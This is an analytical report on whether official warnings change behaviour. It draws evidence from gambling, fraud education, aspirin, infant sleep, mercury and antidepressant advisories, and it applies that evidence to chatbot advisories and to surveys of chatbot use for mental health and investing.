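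In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, tested three safer gambling messages on 4,532 people who had gambled in the past year (Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues, 2025, *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*). Participants saw a simulated gambling site with one of the messages or none. One message came from a real gambling company and explained what support was available. The other two compared limits on spending or time to the safety equipment on a rollercoaster, to present them as normal for everyone, and one of these also asked people to reflect on their own gambling.

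The two rollercoaster messages raised people's average stated likelihood of taking protective steps in the next three months from 21.1% to 24.5%. Bokobza and colleagues treat this increase as the most that behaviour would be likely to change. The benefit was clearest among people with no sign of a gambling problem. For those at some risk, the figures were 32.7% without a message, and 32.4% and 35.4% with the two messages. These differences could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to examine people at high risk separately. Advisories about chatbots may likewise have more effect on cautious users than on the people who most need them.

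The messages more clearly affected whether people played at all. About 8% of those who saw no message left the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. Among people who chose a game, the messages had no clear effect on how much they staked. The participants had come to answer a survey and could not win or lose real money, so many had little reason to stay. Still, the results fit the idea that a warning has more effect before someone starts than afterwards, and suggest that a notice might work best when a person is deciding whether to open a chatbot.

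Many people didn't notice the messages, even though the site had none of the usual promotions to distract them. Minutes later, only 42% of those who were shown the company's message remembered a message about safer gambling. Among those shown the version that asked about their own gambling, 55% remembered one, the highest share.

### Lessons about fraud

Lessons on recognising fraud have nearly the same aim as financial regulators' advisories. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a three-minute video and a written version of the same lesson on 1,976 US adults. The lesson described five techniques that fraudsters use, such as promising enormous returns and creating a sense of urgency. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate offer if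 they had the money.

Three months later, a randomly chosen half of those who had received a lesson got it again in the other format. Six months after the start, everyone rated a larger set of offers.

| Group | Fraudulent offers, straight after | Legitimate offer, straight after | Fraudulent offers, six months | Legitimate offers, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
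| Text | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Video | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| Text and video, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The lesson immediately reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40%, and interest in the legitimate offer by much less. People had therefore learned, at least partly, to tell the two apart, unlike the Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT. After six months, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared. Those who received the second lesson were still 9.5% less interested in the fraudulent offers than people who had no lesson, and no less interested in the legitimate ones. But even they found the fraudulent offers more attractive.

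Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) conclude in the published version of *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* that the effect lasts at least three months "if, and only if, a reminder is provided". The design doesn't quite support that, because they tested people three months after a second lesson but never tested anyone three months after a single one. The second lesson may have worked because it reinforced the first, or just because it was more recent. Either way, a regulator would need to repeat its warning, though the trial doesn't show how often.

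At six months, nearly all the benefit of the second lesson was among the two-thirds of participants with higher financial literacy. Among the third with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, those who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the fraudulent offers than people who had received no lesson. The video had no such effect. This result comes from one of several subgroup comparisons, but it deserves regulators' attention because most official warnings about chatbots and money are written documents.

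A more personal warning may last a little longer or reach people who ignore documents. In a 2014 experiment cited by Burke and colleagues, Scheibe and colleagues telephoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were better at resisting a telemarketing pitch, especially for the scam they had been warned about. However, past victims may be unusually willing to listen, and such calls are expensive.

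Some evidence suggests that fraud education need not frighten people away from legitimate services. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria, where criminals impersonate digital payment providers. Well-timed lessons increased trust in digital financial services and made people more likely to use them in future.

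### What chatbot advisories have in common with successful warnings

Chatbot advisories probably lack repetition more than any other feature. Brewer and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day could see a warning about 600 times in a month. An authority usually publishes an advisory once, and most people who hear about it will hear from a single news story. Even large campaigns may need to continue to stay effective. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (2010), by Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, examined smoking among Florida teenagers after the state ended a successful anti-smoking campaign. Smoking was still falling in the first survey afterwards, but by the second, in 2006, it had risen among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so the rise may have had other causes.

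Repeated warnings can become less effective. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* describes research in four countries in which both graphic and text warnings lost some of their effect over time. An authority could reduce this loss by repeating its advice when people have a new reason to listen. For example, the FCA could publicise its tips before the end of each tax year, and doctors could ask about chatbots whenever they see a patient about depression.

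Timing is also a problem, because people may read an advisory long before they need it. Smokers see the warning when they take out a cigarette, and participants in the fraud trial rated the offers straight after the lesson. This is less of a problem with advice for relatives, since a parent can reread a list of warning signs when a child becomes withdrawn.

Advisories about psychological harm can be vivid because they can describe real cases. Financial regulators can give more specific warnings, such as that users can't take complaints to the ombudsman. That warning is more like a statement of how much of gamblers' money a machine keeps than like the gambling slogan "When the fun stops, stop".

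The best advisories offer a clear action that is easy to take. Phoning 111 or looking up a tax allowance is at least as easy as putting a cigarette back in the pack, but advice to find a therapist is much harder to follow.

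## What people did after earlier official advisories

Researchers have tracked what people did after official advisories about aspirin, infant sleep, fish and prescription drugs. These natural experiments resemble a chatbot advisory more closely than any randomised trial does, but each result has other possible explanations.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the liver and brain, almost always in children and usually after flu or chickenpox. It killed 31% of the US patients whose outcomes doctors reported. Studies around 1980 linked it to aspirin, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began warning doctors and parents against giving aspirin to children with these infections. The Surgeon General issued an advisory in June 1982, and a warning label became mandatory in 1986.

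*Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) gives the number of cases that doctors and hospitals reported to a national register. There were 555 in 1980, an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, and no more than two a year from 1994 to 1997. CDC's *Reye Syndrome* gives a provisional count of 190 for 1984, so cases had already fallen by about two-thirds before the label became compulsory in 1986.

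The register has no comparison group, and other things changed too. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, suggests that doctors may once have diagnosed the syndrome too often, that better tests now identify inherited disorders that resemble it, and that flu became less common. Doctors may also have stopped reporting cases. For 1991 to 1994, *Epidemiology of Reye's syndrome, United States, 1991-1994* (2000) compares 48 reported cases with an estimated 284 hospital admissions. Even if every admission was a true case, the average of about 71 a year is still 87% below the number reported in 1980.

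Other evidence suggests that the warnings reduced cases. Belay and colleagues cite studies showing that parents gave children less aspirin afterwards. Among patients tested, the share with detectable aspirin-type drugs in their blood fell from 84% in 1981–1986 to 67% in 1987–1997. Britain issued its own warning in June 1986, and reported cases then fell there as well. Better tests or milder flu could explain both declines only if they arrived at different times in the two countries. The warnings therefore probably prevented hundreds of cases a year, although nobody can separate the effect of the official advice from that of news coverage and doctors' conversations with parents.

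### Putting infants to sleep on their backs

Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is the diagnosis for an infant's death that remains unexplained after an investigation. In 1992 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to put healthy infants to sleep on their fronts, and a national campaign, Back to Sleep, followed in 1994. In household surveys, the share of infants whose parents put them to sleep on their fronts fell from about 70% in 1992 to about 24% in 1996. Over the same four years the SIDS rate fell by nearly 40%, from 1.2 deaths per 1,000 births to a little over 0.7.

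The main rival explanation for the decline in SIDS is a change in diagnosis. Coroners increasingly recorded sudden infant deaths as accidental suffocation or as having an unknown cause, which lowers the SIDS rate even if just as many infants die. This change accounts for much of the decline after about 1999 but much less of the earlier decline, because total deaths among infants older than a month also fell during the 1990s. Britain and New Zealand ran their own campaigns and saw similar falls, which makes a coincidence less likely.

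Each piece of advice asked parents to make one easy, inexpensive change. Parents could buy acetaminophen (also called paracetamol, and sold in the US as Tylenol) instead of aspirin. Putting a baby to sleep on its back required no purchase, though some babies sleep less soundly that way.

### Mercury in fish

The US advice on mercury was harder to follow. In January 2001 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised young children, nursing mothers and women who were or might become pregnant to avoid several large species of fish and to eat no more than 12 ounces of fish a week in total. Mercury can damage a child's developing nervous system, but fish is the main source of certain omega-3 fatty acids, which help infants' brains develop and may protect adults' hearts. The best response for most families was therefore to switch to different fish, such as salmon, without eating less fish overall.

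Oken and colleagues (2003), in *Decline in fish consumption among pregnant women after a national mercury advisory*, surveyed 2,235 pregnant women in eastern Massachusetts before and after the advisory. The women ate about 1.4 fewer servings of fish a month afterwards, and the share eating more than three servings a week fell from 15% to 11%, according to a fish-industry news report, *Harvard Study Refutes Mercury 'Survey'*. The study compared the women's diets with the earlier trend but had no comparison group of people the advice wasn't meant for, so other influences could have contributed to the decline.

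*Mercury advisories* (Shimshack, Ward and Beatty, 2007) used about 10,500 two-week spending diaries from 1999 to 2002 to compare households with young children, which the advisory targeted, with households without them. The targeted households cut the share of their food budget spent on canned fish by about 22% relative to the others, though the statistical evidence for this overall figure is modest.

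The response differed greatly by education. Among targeted households, those headed by college graduates cut their share by about half relative to those without a degree. Targeted households without a degree hardly differed from untargeted ones. For households that neither had a degree nor bought newspapers or magazines, the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 13%. Health-conscious households, identified by their spending on fruit, vegetables and tobacco, showed no clear response as a group. Being able to hear about the advisory and understand it apparently mattered more than an interest in health.

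Some people responded even though they had no need to. Households without young children that bought newspapers or magazines cut their share by 29% relative to similar households that bought neither. An advisory about teenagers and companion chatbots might likewise deter adults who read the news and use chatbots safely, while some families never see it.

In *Mercury advisories and household health trade-offs* (2010), Shimshack and Ward examined whether families switched to safer fish. They followed 14,821 households that scanned their shopping at home from 2000 to 2002. They matched each fish product to the typical mercury and omega-3 content of its species. The comparison group was households without children or pregnant women.

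| Change in at-risk households after the advisory | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mercury | −17% |
| Omega-3 | −21% |
| All fish and shellfish | −21% |
| White tuna (high in mercury) | −14% |
| Salmon (low in mercury, high in omega-3) | −28% |

After the FDA's advisory on mercury in fish, at-risk households bought less of every common type of fish. They did not cut back more on high-mercury species, and the differences between species could be due to chance. The number of people eating more than the 12-ounce limit fell by about half, which was a success by the FDA's standard. But only about 5% of households had exceeded the limit, and the number of at-risk people eating almost no fish rose by nearly 60%. Households with a graduate reduced their mercury intake by 28% and their omega-3 intake by 23%. Households without a graduate reduced their omega-3 intake by about 20%, with no measurable reduction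 in mercury.

To see whether the advisory did good overall, Shimshack and Ward put these changes into an existing model of the effects on children's IQ, heart disease and stroke. Their central estimate was a net loss of $30 per at-risk household. If families had replaced high-mercury fish with other fish, the estimate would have been a gain of $587. The loss is too small and uncertain to show that the advisory did harm, since the estimate depends on many assumptions about health and covers only packaged fish eaten at home. The missed gain is more informative because it shows how much depended on the part of the advice that people ignored.

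Blood test results are more favourable. The review *Which Fish Should I Eat?* cites national data showing that Americans' blood mercury fell between 1999 and 2004 although they ate as much fish as before. Maron's *The Mercury's Falling...in Women's Seafood Consumption* reports that by 2010 it had fallen by 34% among women of childbearing age. Women may therefore have learned to choose safer fish, perhaps after the period that the shopping data cover. Blood tests also reflect restaurant meals and fresh fish, which the shopping data leave out. But without a comparison group, they can't show that the advisory caused the change.

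More specific advice may help. Bermuda's health authorities told pregnant women which fish to avoid, such as swordfish, and which to eat instead, such as anchovies. *Examining the Impact of a Public Health Message on Fish Consumption* (Pirkle, Peek-Ball and colleagues, 2015) reports that mercury levels in pregnant women there had fallen to about a fifth of their 2003 level, though again there was no comparison group. In England, the official advice also encourages eating some fish. *Fish Consumption during Pregnancy in Relation to National Guidance in England* (Beasant, Ingram and Taylor, 2023) reports that women said they ate less fish, both oily and white, during pregnancy, and some gave it up altogether. Only 36% ate as much as the guidance recommends.

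The most recent European evidence comes from *Frequency of consumption of different fish, crustacean and mollusc species* (Bearth, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), which reports surveys done for the European Food Safety Authority in 2023 and late 2024. Between the surveys, most of the ten countries with updated advice on mercury in fish issued it, while five comparison countries had not updated theirs. People in both groups of countries reported eating more fish in the second survey, including the species with the most mercury. The study could have missed a small effect, because about nine in ten of the people contacted at random did not take part and two of the ten countries had issued their advice shortly before the first survey. People who changed what they ate named family, friends, television and online platforms as the main influences, and mentioned official websites less often.

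### Antidepressants and young people

A warning can also discourage people from getting treatment they need. In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18, especially soon after they start treatment. It required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, in January 2005 and extended it to adults up to age 24 in May 2007, according to The Hospitalist. The FDA's pooled analysis of short trials in children and teenagers supported the warning. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, though nobody in the trials died by suicide.

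The FDA wanted its antidepressant warnings to make doctors watch young patients more closely. Instead, many young people stopped getting the drugs. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) used insurance records from 2000 to 2010, including those of about 1.1 million adolescents, to compare antidepressant use after the warnings with the earlier trend projected forward. By the second year, use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It also fell by 14.5% among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not cover.

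Lu and colleagues also found that poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind, rose by almost 22% among adolescents relative to the trend, or about two more poisonings per 100,000 adolescents. They used these poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts. Contemporary Pediatrics' *After drug warning, teen suicide attempts jump* reported a rise in suicide attempts without explaining that the study had measured poisonings. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

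The psychiatrist Mark Olfson objected to using psychotropic drug poisonings as a measure of suicide attempts. He told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that most suicide attempts by young people don't involve these drugs, and most poisonings with them are not suicide attempts. Accidental poisonings from stimulants had also risen substantially, so the increase in psychotropic drug poisonings could reflect drug misuse. The National Elf Service, which appraises mental health research, points out that Lu and colleagues assumed in their prediction that antidepressants relieve depression in this age group. If the drugs help adolescents only a little, a fall in prescriptions is a less plausible cause of more attempts.

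The fall in antidepressant use is well established, but the rise in suicide attempts is not. The adult figures give the researchers some support, since adults had a smaller fall in treatment and no clear rise in poisonings. But stimulant misuse could also have increased more among young people than among older adults.

Ten years later, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the whole literature and found 34 studies of depression and suicide-related outcomes, 11 of which met its standards for research design. According to Patient Care Online (2024), Soumerai concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment for depression and increased suicide, with no sign of a benefit, and recommended that the FDA downgrade or remove the boxed warning. The purpose of the warnings was to have doctors monitor patients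 more closely, but the review found only one study of whether they did, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

The agreement among the 11 studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they all concern one series of warnings in one country. Anything else that affected young Americans' mental health in those years could bias them all in the same direction. Soumerai, Lu and Jeanne Madden co-wrote both the 2014 study and the review, so they were partly judging their own work. Almost nobody has checked whether monitoring improved, so the absence of an observed benefit means little.

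Less treatment could lead to more suicidal behaviour even though, in the trials, patients taking antidepressants had more of it than those taking a placebo. The patients on placebo still saw a doctor regularly, and the trials lasted only weeks or months. A teenager whose parents avoid antidepressants after a news report may never get a diagnosis, and so miss out on appointments and the chance of psychotherapy as well as the pills. If the warnings did harm, it could have come from this loss of care, even though the risk they described was real.

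A warning against using chatbots for mental health could have a similar side effect if it kept people from using a chatbot that would have prompted them to see a doctor.

### A warning without good evidence

People also respond to warnings that have little evidence behind them. At a White House briefing with the president and the head of the FDA on 22 September 2025, officials said that taking acetaminophen during pregnancy might be linked to autism. They also promoted leucovorin, a drug related to the vitamin folate, as a possible autism treatment. No new clinical trial or change in medical guidelines accompanied the claims.

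Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used a database covering more than 1,600 US hospitals to compare prescribing after a White House briefing on autism with the previous trend. Emergency departments gave pregnant women about 10% less acetaminophen than expected, and the shortfall reached 20% in the third week, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose to 71% above the expected level. The analysis ran until 7 December and included 88,857 emergency visits by pregnant women and, for comparison, 853,216 by other women, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing*.

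The briefing is the most likely cause, given the timing and the focus on the two named drugs, although the researchers caution that their design can't prove it. The records don't show whether patients refused acetaminophen or doctors stopped offering it. Michigan Public's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026) points out that the records also leave out women deciding whether to take it at home, and adds that use was already returning to normal.

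The aspirin warning was easy to follow because acetaminophen was a cheap substitute. Pregnant women had no equally safe alternative to acetaminophen, and Scientific American's *Tylenol orders in pregnant people plummeted* notes that untreated fever in pregnancy raises the risk of miscarriage, birth defects and premature birth. So a prominent enough speaker can change behaviour within weeks even when the advice is bad. A fall in chatbot use after an advisory would show that people had heard it, but not whether it had helped them.

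### The typical drug warning

The famous cases exaggerate what an advisory usually does, because researchers and journalists pay more attention to large changes. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, reduced this problem by choosing advisories by fixed rules. They screened 128 and kept 24, from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States. For each, they compared prescribing over the following 11 months with the earlier trend, then subtracted the change in a country that had issued no such advisory, or in an earlier period if no country was suitable.

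Use of the drug fell by an average of 5.8% (confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%) after the 20 advisories that did not concern doses. The four about doses had no detectable effect, but four are too few to rule one out. Morrow and colleagues excluded cases in which another intervention, such as a second advisory, came within six months, so their average describes the effect of a notice published once without follow-up, as most chatbot advisories are. A small fall doesn't necessarily mean an advisory failed, since many of the drug advisories only told doctors to keep a risk in mind.

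A 2012 review by Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues covered 49 studies of FDA warnings, a third of them about antidepressants. Some warnings had a strong, immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, they usually prescribed the drug less and increased monitoring only slightly and briefly. Doctors may find it easier to avoid a drug than to add blood tests or appointments. Warnings for one group of patients often reduced use among others too, according to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

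The American Psychological Association's advisory is one of the more careful ones about chatbots, and accepts them as a supplement to therapy. Readers of such advisories may simplify "use it with care" to "don't use it", or ignore the advice altogether.

Researchers disagree about whether precise instructions help. American Medical News (2012) reported that the FDA had most success with clear messages that it repeated over time. Morrow and colleagues cite an earlier British review in which advisories that restricted a drug's approved uses changed prescribing by 34%, while those that only asked doctors to be aware of a risk changed it by 11%. But in their own analysis, advisories with explicit prescribing advice did no better than those without it. Restrictions on a drug's approved uses may work mainly because doctors treat them as rules. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that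 find a large effect, which would inflate figures from a review of published studies.

### Conditions of success

The warnings that clearly helped, about aspirin and infant sleep, had four things in common.

The aspirin warnings asked parents to do one specific thing, and parents knew whether their child had taken aspirin. The mercury advice required people to remember a weekly limit and several species of fish, and many people simplified it to "eat less fish".

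Aspirin had a cheap substitute, acetaminophen, which also brings down a fever. Salmon could have replaced tuna in the same way, but families had to know that it was safer, and it often cost more.

Trusted doctors, nurses and pharmacists passed the advice on. They talk to almost every new parent, including those who don't read newspapers. The FDA did write to doctors about mercury, but people's responses varied with education and readership, which suggests that many families depended on the news.

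People who followed the aspirin warning gave up little that they enjoyed or needed. This is the clearest difference between that warning and the warnings about antidepressants and acetaminophen in pregnancy.

These conditions are better at predicting whether a warning does good than how many people respond to it. Antidepressant use among adolescents fell by nearly a third even though psychotherapy was often hard to get. An authority that looks only at the size of the response could therefore mistake a harmful warning for a successful one.

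The list of four conditions also rests on very few cases, and the successes share other features that may matter as much. In those cases, parents were protecting a child from death, and only for a limited period of the child's life. Nobody has tested the conditions by varying them one at a time, so they are more useful for spotting likely problems than as a formula for success.

The table applies them to two common pieces of advice about chatbots, with the aspirin warning as a standard. The ratings are judgements.

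| Condition | No aspirin for children with flu or chickenpox | Do not use chatbots as therapists | Do not rely only on AI for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific act | Yes | No: few users would call their chats therapy | Partly: it asks for a second source, but not which one |
| Cheap substitute | Yes: acetaminophen | Partly: helplines are free, but regular care often isn't | Partly: official websites are free, but personal advice isn't |
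| Trusted go-between | Yes: doctors and pharmacists | Partly: doctors could ask, but many users see none | No: most people have no adviser |
| Little pleasure or need lost | Yes | No | Yes: they can keep using the chatbot |

If "partly" counts as half, the advice about therapy meets one of the four conditions and the advice about investing meets two. An authority could improve both by making them narrower. For example, it could tell investors, "Before you sell shares, look up this year's tax allowance on the government's website." It could also say, "If you are thinking about suicide, phone this number, even if you are also talking to a chatbot." Each message recommends one action and provides an alternative to the chatbot, and the second doesn't require people to give anything up.

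### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the drug warnings worked through prescribers. A prescriber who read the notice could withhold the drug from many patients, including those who had not heard of the danger. People can use a chatbot without anyone's approval, so the 5.8% average for drug advisories may overstate the effect of advisories about chatbots.

Aspirin is also easy to keep out of a sick child's reach. People who use a general-purpose chatbot for homework or work emails still have it on their phones, so those who decide not to confide in it have to stick to that decision every time they open it. In this respect, advising people not to confide in a chatbot is more like telling them to eat less of a food they keep in the kitchen.

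Unlike aspirin, a chatbot can change when a company updates it. People who have learned to avoid chatbots because of a particular fault may keep avoiding them after a company has fixed it. People may also keep using a chatbot when a new version is worse than the one an authority examined.

The effects of chatbot advisories would also be harder to measure. Reye's syndrome had a case definition and a national register before the warnings began, so researchers could count later cases. Insurance companies recorded every antidepressant prescription. No comparable register exists for chatbot-related delusions or for pensions that people damaged by following a chatbot's advice. To run a study like those of aspirin or antidepressants, outside researchers would need access to chatbot companies' records of what users ask and how often they return, together with health or financial records. An authority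 that wants to know whether its advisory worked would have to arrange data collection and access before publishing it, because researchers can't reconstruct the earlier trend if nobody recorded it.

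## Surveys of what chatbot users know and do

Researchers can't yet track the effects of chatbot advisories through medical or financial records, so they depend largely on surveys. Surveys are good at showing whether people already know what an advisory would tell them, but much worse at showing whether an advisory had any effect.

### What young investors already know

The FCA surveyed 666 people in the UK online on 24 July 2026, shortly before it published five tips on investing with AI. All were aged 18 to 40 and either owned investments or would consider buying some within a year.

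| Topic | Answers | Share a warning could still inform or persuade |
|---|---|---|
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% knew | 27% |
| Users need to check the AI's sources | 86% knew | 14% |
| Whether regulation covers AI-generated financial information | 44% wrongly thought so | At least 44% |
| Whether they could get compensation if AI advice went wrong | 32% wrongly thought so | At least 32% |
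| Investing on the AI's output alone | 38% thought it fine | 38% |

Nearly three-quarters of these investors would learn nothing new from the line "AI can make mistakes". A warning about the lack of compensation would correct a mistake that people are unlikely to discover until they have lost money, whereas frequent chatbot users will probably notice errors themselves. But the two gaps are closer in size than the FCA's headline figures suggest, since 27% didn't know that AI can be inaccurate and 32% expected compensation. Some of those who thought that regulation applied may also have been thinking of a bank's own chatbot, for which the bank does answer to the FCA.

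Of the respondents, 86% understood the need to check sources and 38% would invest on an AI's output alone. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have held both views. Whether it is fine to invest this way is a judgement, and knowing the facts doesn't seem to settle it. Perhaps some of these respondents counted checking the sources as part of using the AI. The others already know the advice in the FCA's tip and need a reason to act on it.

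### Beliefs about chatbots and mental health

Many Americans already share the health authorities' worries. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, 19% thought the opposite, and 27% were unsure. The figures for depression were similar. An advisory might be most informative to the people who are unsure, but they are disproportionately over 65, and people that age seldom use chatbots.

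Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 49% expecting chatbots to do more harm than good for loneliness. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that they are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. The young people who do so may not be the ones with misgivings, since 23% of adults under 30 thought that chatbots mostly help with loneliness, and the fifth who get emotional support from chatbots could all be in that group.

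A March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, provides better evidence that people can worry about a risk and take it anyway. It found that 41% of those who had used AI for health advice in the past year had given a chatbot personal medical information, such as test results. Of those who had, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of that information, though only a quarter were very concerned. They may have decided that the answer was worth the risk, or started worrying afterwards. Either way, an authority can't assume that people who share its concern will follow its advice.

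People also seem to be growing more confident that they can spot a chatbot's errors. In 2024 KFF found that 42% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether information from a chatbot was true. By May 2026 the figure was 56%, according to KFF (2026), but that question was only about health information. Confidence was higher among those who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who rarely or never did (51%). Neither poll tested whether people could tell true information from false.

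### Who uses chatbots for support

eSafety's *Talking to machines* reports a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Only 8% had used a companion chatbot, while 78% had used an AI assistant, eSafety's term for chatbots that companies present mainly as tools for information and learning. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons, such as advice on what to do in a situation or a chat about their feelings. That is about 39% of all the children, nearly five times as many as had used a companion chatbot.

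eSafety's advisory of February 2025 concentrated on companion chatbots. A parent who read it and found only ChatGPT on a child's phone could easily have concluded that there was nothing to discuss. Yet among children who had used either type, 20% had asked for advice about their mental health or well-being, and 20% reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction.

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that nearly one-fifth of people aged 12 to 21 in the United States used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. This matches the 19.2% in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,009 young people. About 92% of those users rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, and 63% had told nobody they used a chatbot this way. The survey was in November 2025, the same month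 the American Psychological Association advised people to tell their clinicians which chatbots they use, so the 63% is a useful baseline for measuring whether young people become more open about their use.

Such figures depend heavily on how a survey defines support. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) states that three in four US teenagers use AI for companionship, which it defines broadly to include emotional support. When the Pew Research Center asked teenagers in autumn 2025 whether they had used chatbots to get emotional support or advice, 12% said yes. Changing the question could therefore change the result far more than any advisory is likely to.

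Chatbot use may be highest among the people health authorities worry about most. A quarter of the 2,020 students surveyed at one British university had used AI for mental health support in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low well-being, according to the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026). Unhappy students probably have more reason to look for support, so this doesn't show that chatbots made them unhappy.

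### Chatbots in place of care

A survey for the British charity Mind suggests that only a minority of people who use chatbots for their mental health do so because they can't get professional help, although that is a common explanation. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that 60% of people who had used chatbots this way in the past year had done so instead of using formal support, such as a GP or talking therapy. Of that 60%, 18% could not get formal support, 11% said the existing options did not meet their needs, and 31% preferred AI.

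Shorter waiting lists would help the first group but might do little for people who prefer a chatbot. Those people would need a service with some of the same attractions. KFF found that 65% of Americans who used AI for health gave quick information or support as a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

Access to care is a bigger factor for some Americans than for others. In the same poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults, though this may be partly because uninsured people tend to be younger. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason they used AI for health was that they lacked a regular provider or an appointment. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that in a separate survey by Gallup and the research group West Health, 14% of recent users could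 not pay for a doctor's visit and 27% did not want to.

Many people use chatbots alongside professional care. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice as those who had not. Chatbots may replace friends more often than therapists. In a YouGov survey for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, 31% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of talking to a friend, and 20% had used it instead of speaking to a therapist (*Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*). Official warnings mostly compare chatbots with therapists, so they have little relevance to people who would otherwise have texted a friend.

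"Instead of" is also hard to interpret. A person who used a chatbot instead of seeing a GP might have seen the GP without chatbots, or might have told nobody. To estimate what people would lose by following its warning, an authority needs to know which is more common, but respondents may not know what they would have done.

### Reports of harm

Some surveys ask users whether chatbots have harmed them. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a British poll in which 11% of those who had used chatbots for mental health support said the chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis. Two-thirds of users in the same poll found chatbots beneficial, according to STV News' *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health*. The 11% figure may be too high because polls tend to overstate rare experiences. If one respondent in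 20 ticks boxes carelessly, those answers alone could account for a good part of it. Worsening symptoms may also have led people to use the chatbots.

Clinicians can judge symptoms better, but they know only what patients tell them, and most of the young users in the US survey had told nobody. In the American Psychological Association's poll of psychologists, 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 36% said patients were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree. The psychologists' views fit advice to use chatbots with care better than advice to avoid them. Although 93% had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, 54% were comfortable with some patients doing so, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available.

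In the British Psychological Society's poll, 76% of respondents said that AI was harming clients' well-being. Newton also reports that practitioners had seen a "49% rise" in patients using AI for support over 12 months. This could mean the number of such patients grew by 49%, or that 49% of practitioners had noticed an increase. The second seems more likely, since few therapists would have kept a count.

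In a survey of its members, BACP found that 28% had noticed clients getting unhelpful advice from AI. Like the psychologists' figures, this is a share of therapists, not clients.

### Use before and after the warnings

Several organisations have measured chatbot use more than once since 2024. The Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked any chatbot use among US adults, and RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) compares the November 2025 survey of young people with a similar one from a year earlier. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, gives its latest figure in *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, and YouthLink Scotland's *AI is on the rise* reports an earlier Ofcom figure.

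| Survey | Behaviour | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, US adults | Use AI for health information at least monthly | 17% (June 2024) | 29% (May 2026) |
| Pew Research Center, US adults | Use chatbots at all | 33% (August 2024) | 51% (June 2026) |
| RAND, US ages 12 to 21 | Have used chatbots for mental health advice | 13.1% (a year earlier) | 19.2% (November 2025) |
| Ofcom, UK adults | Use AI tools | About 30% | 54% (2026) |

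All four figures rose substantially. Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one. If anything, this would make the increase look smaller, because people who tried a chatbot once and gave up would count only under the old wording.

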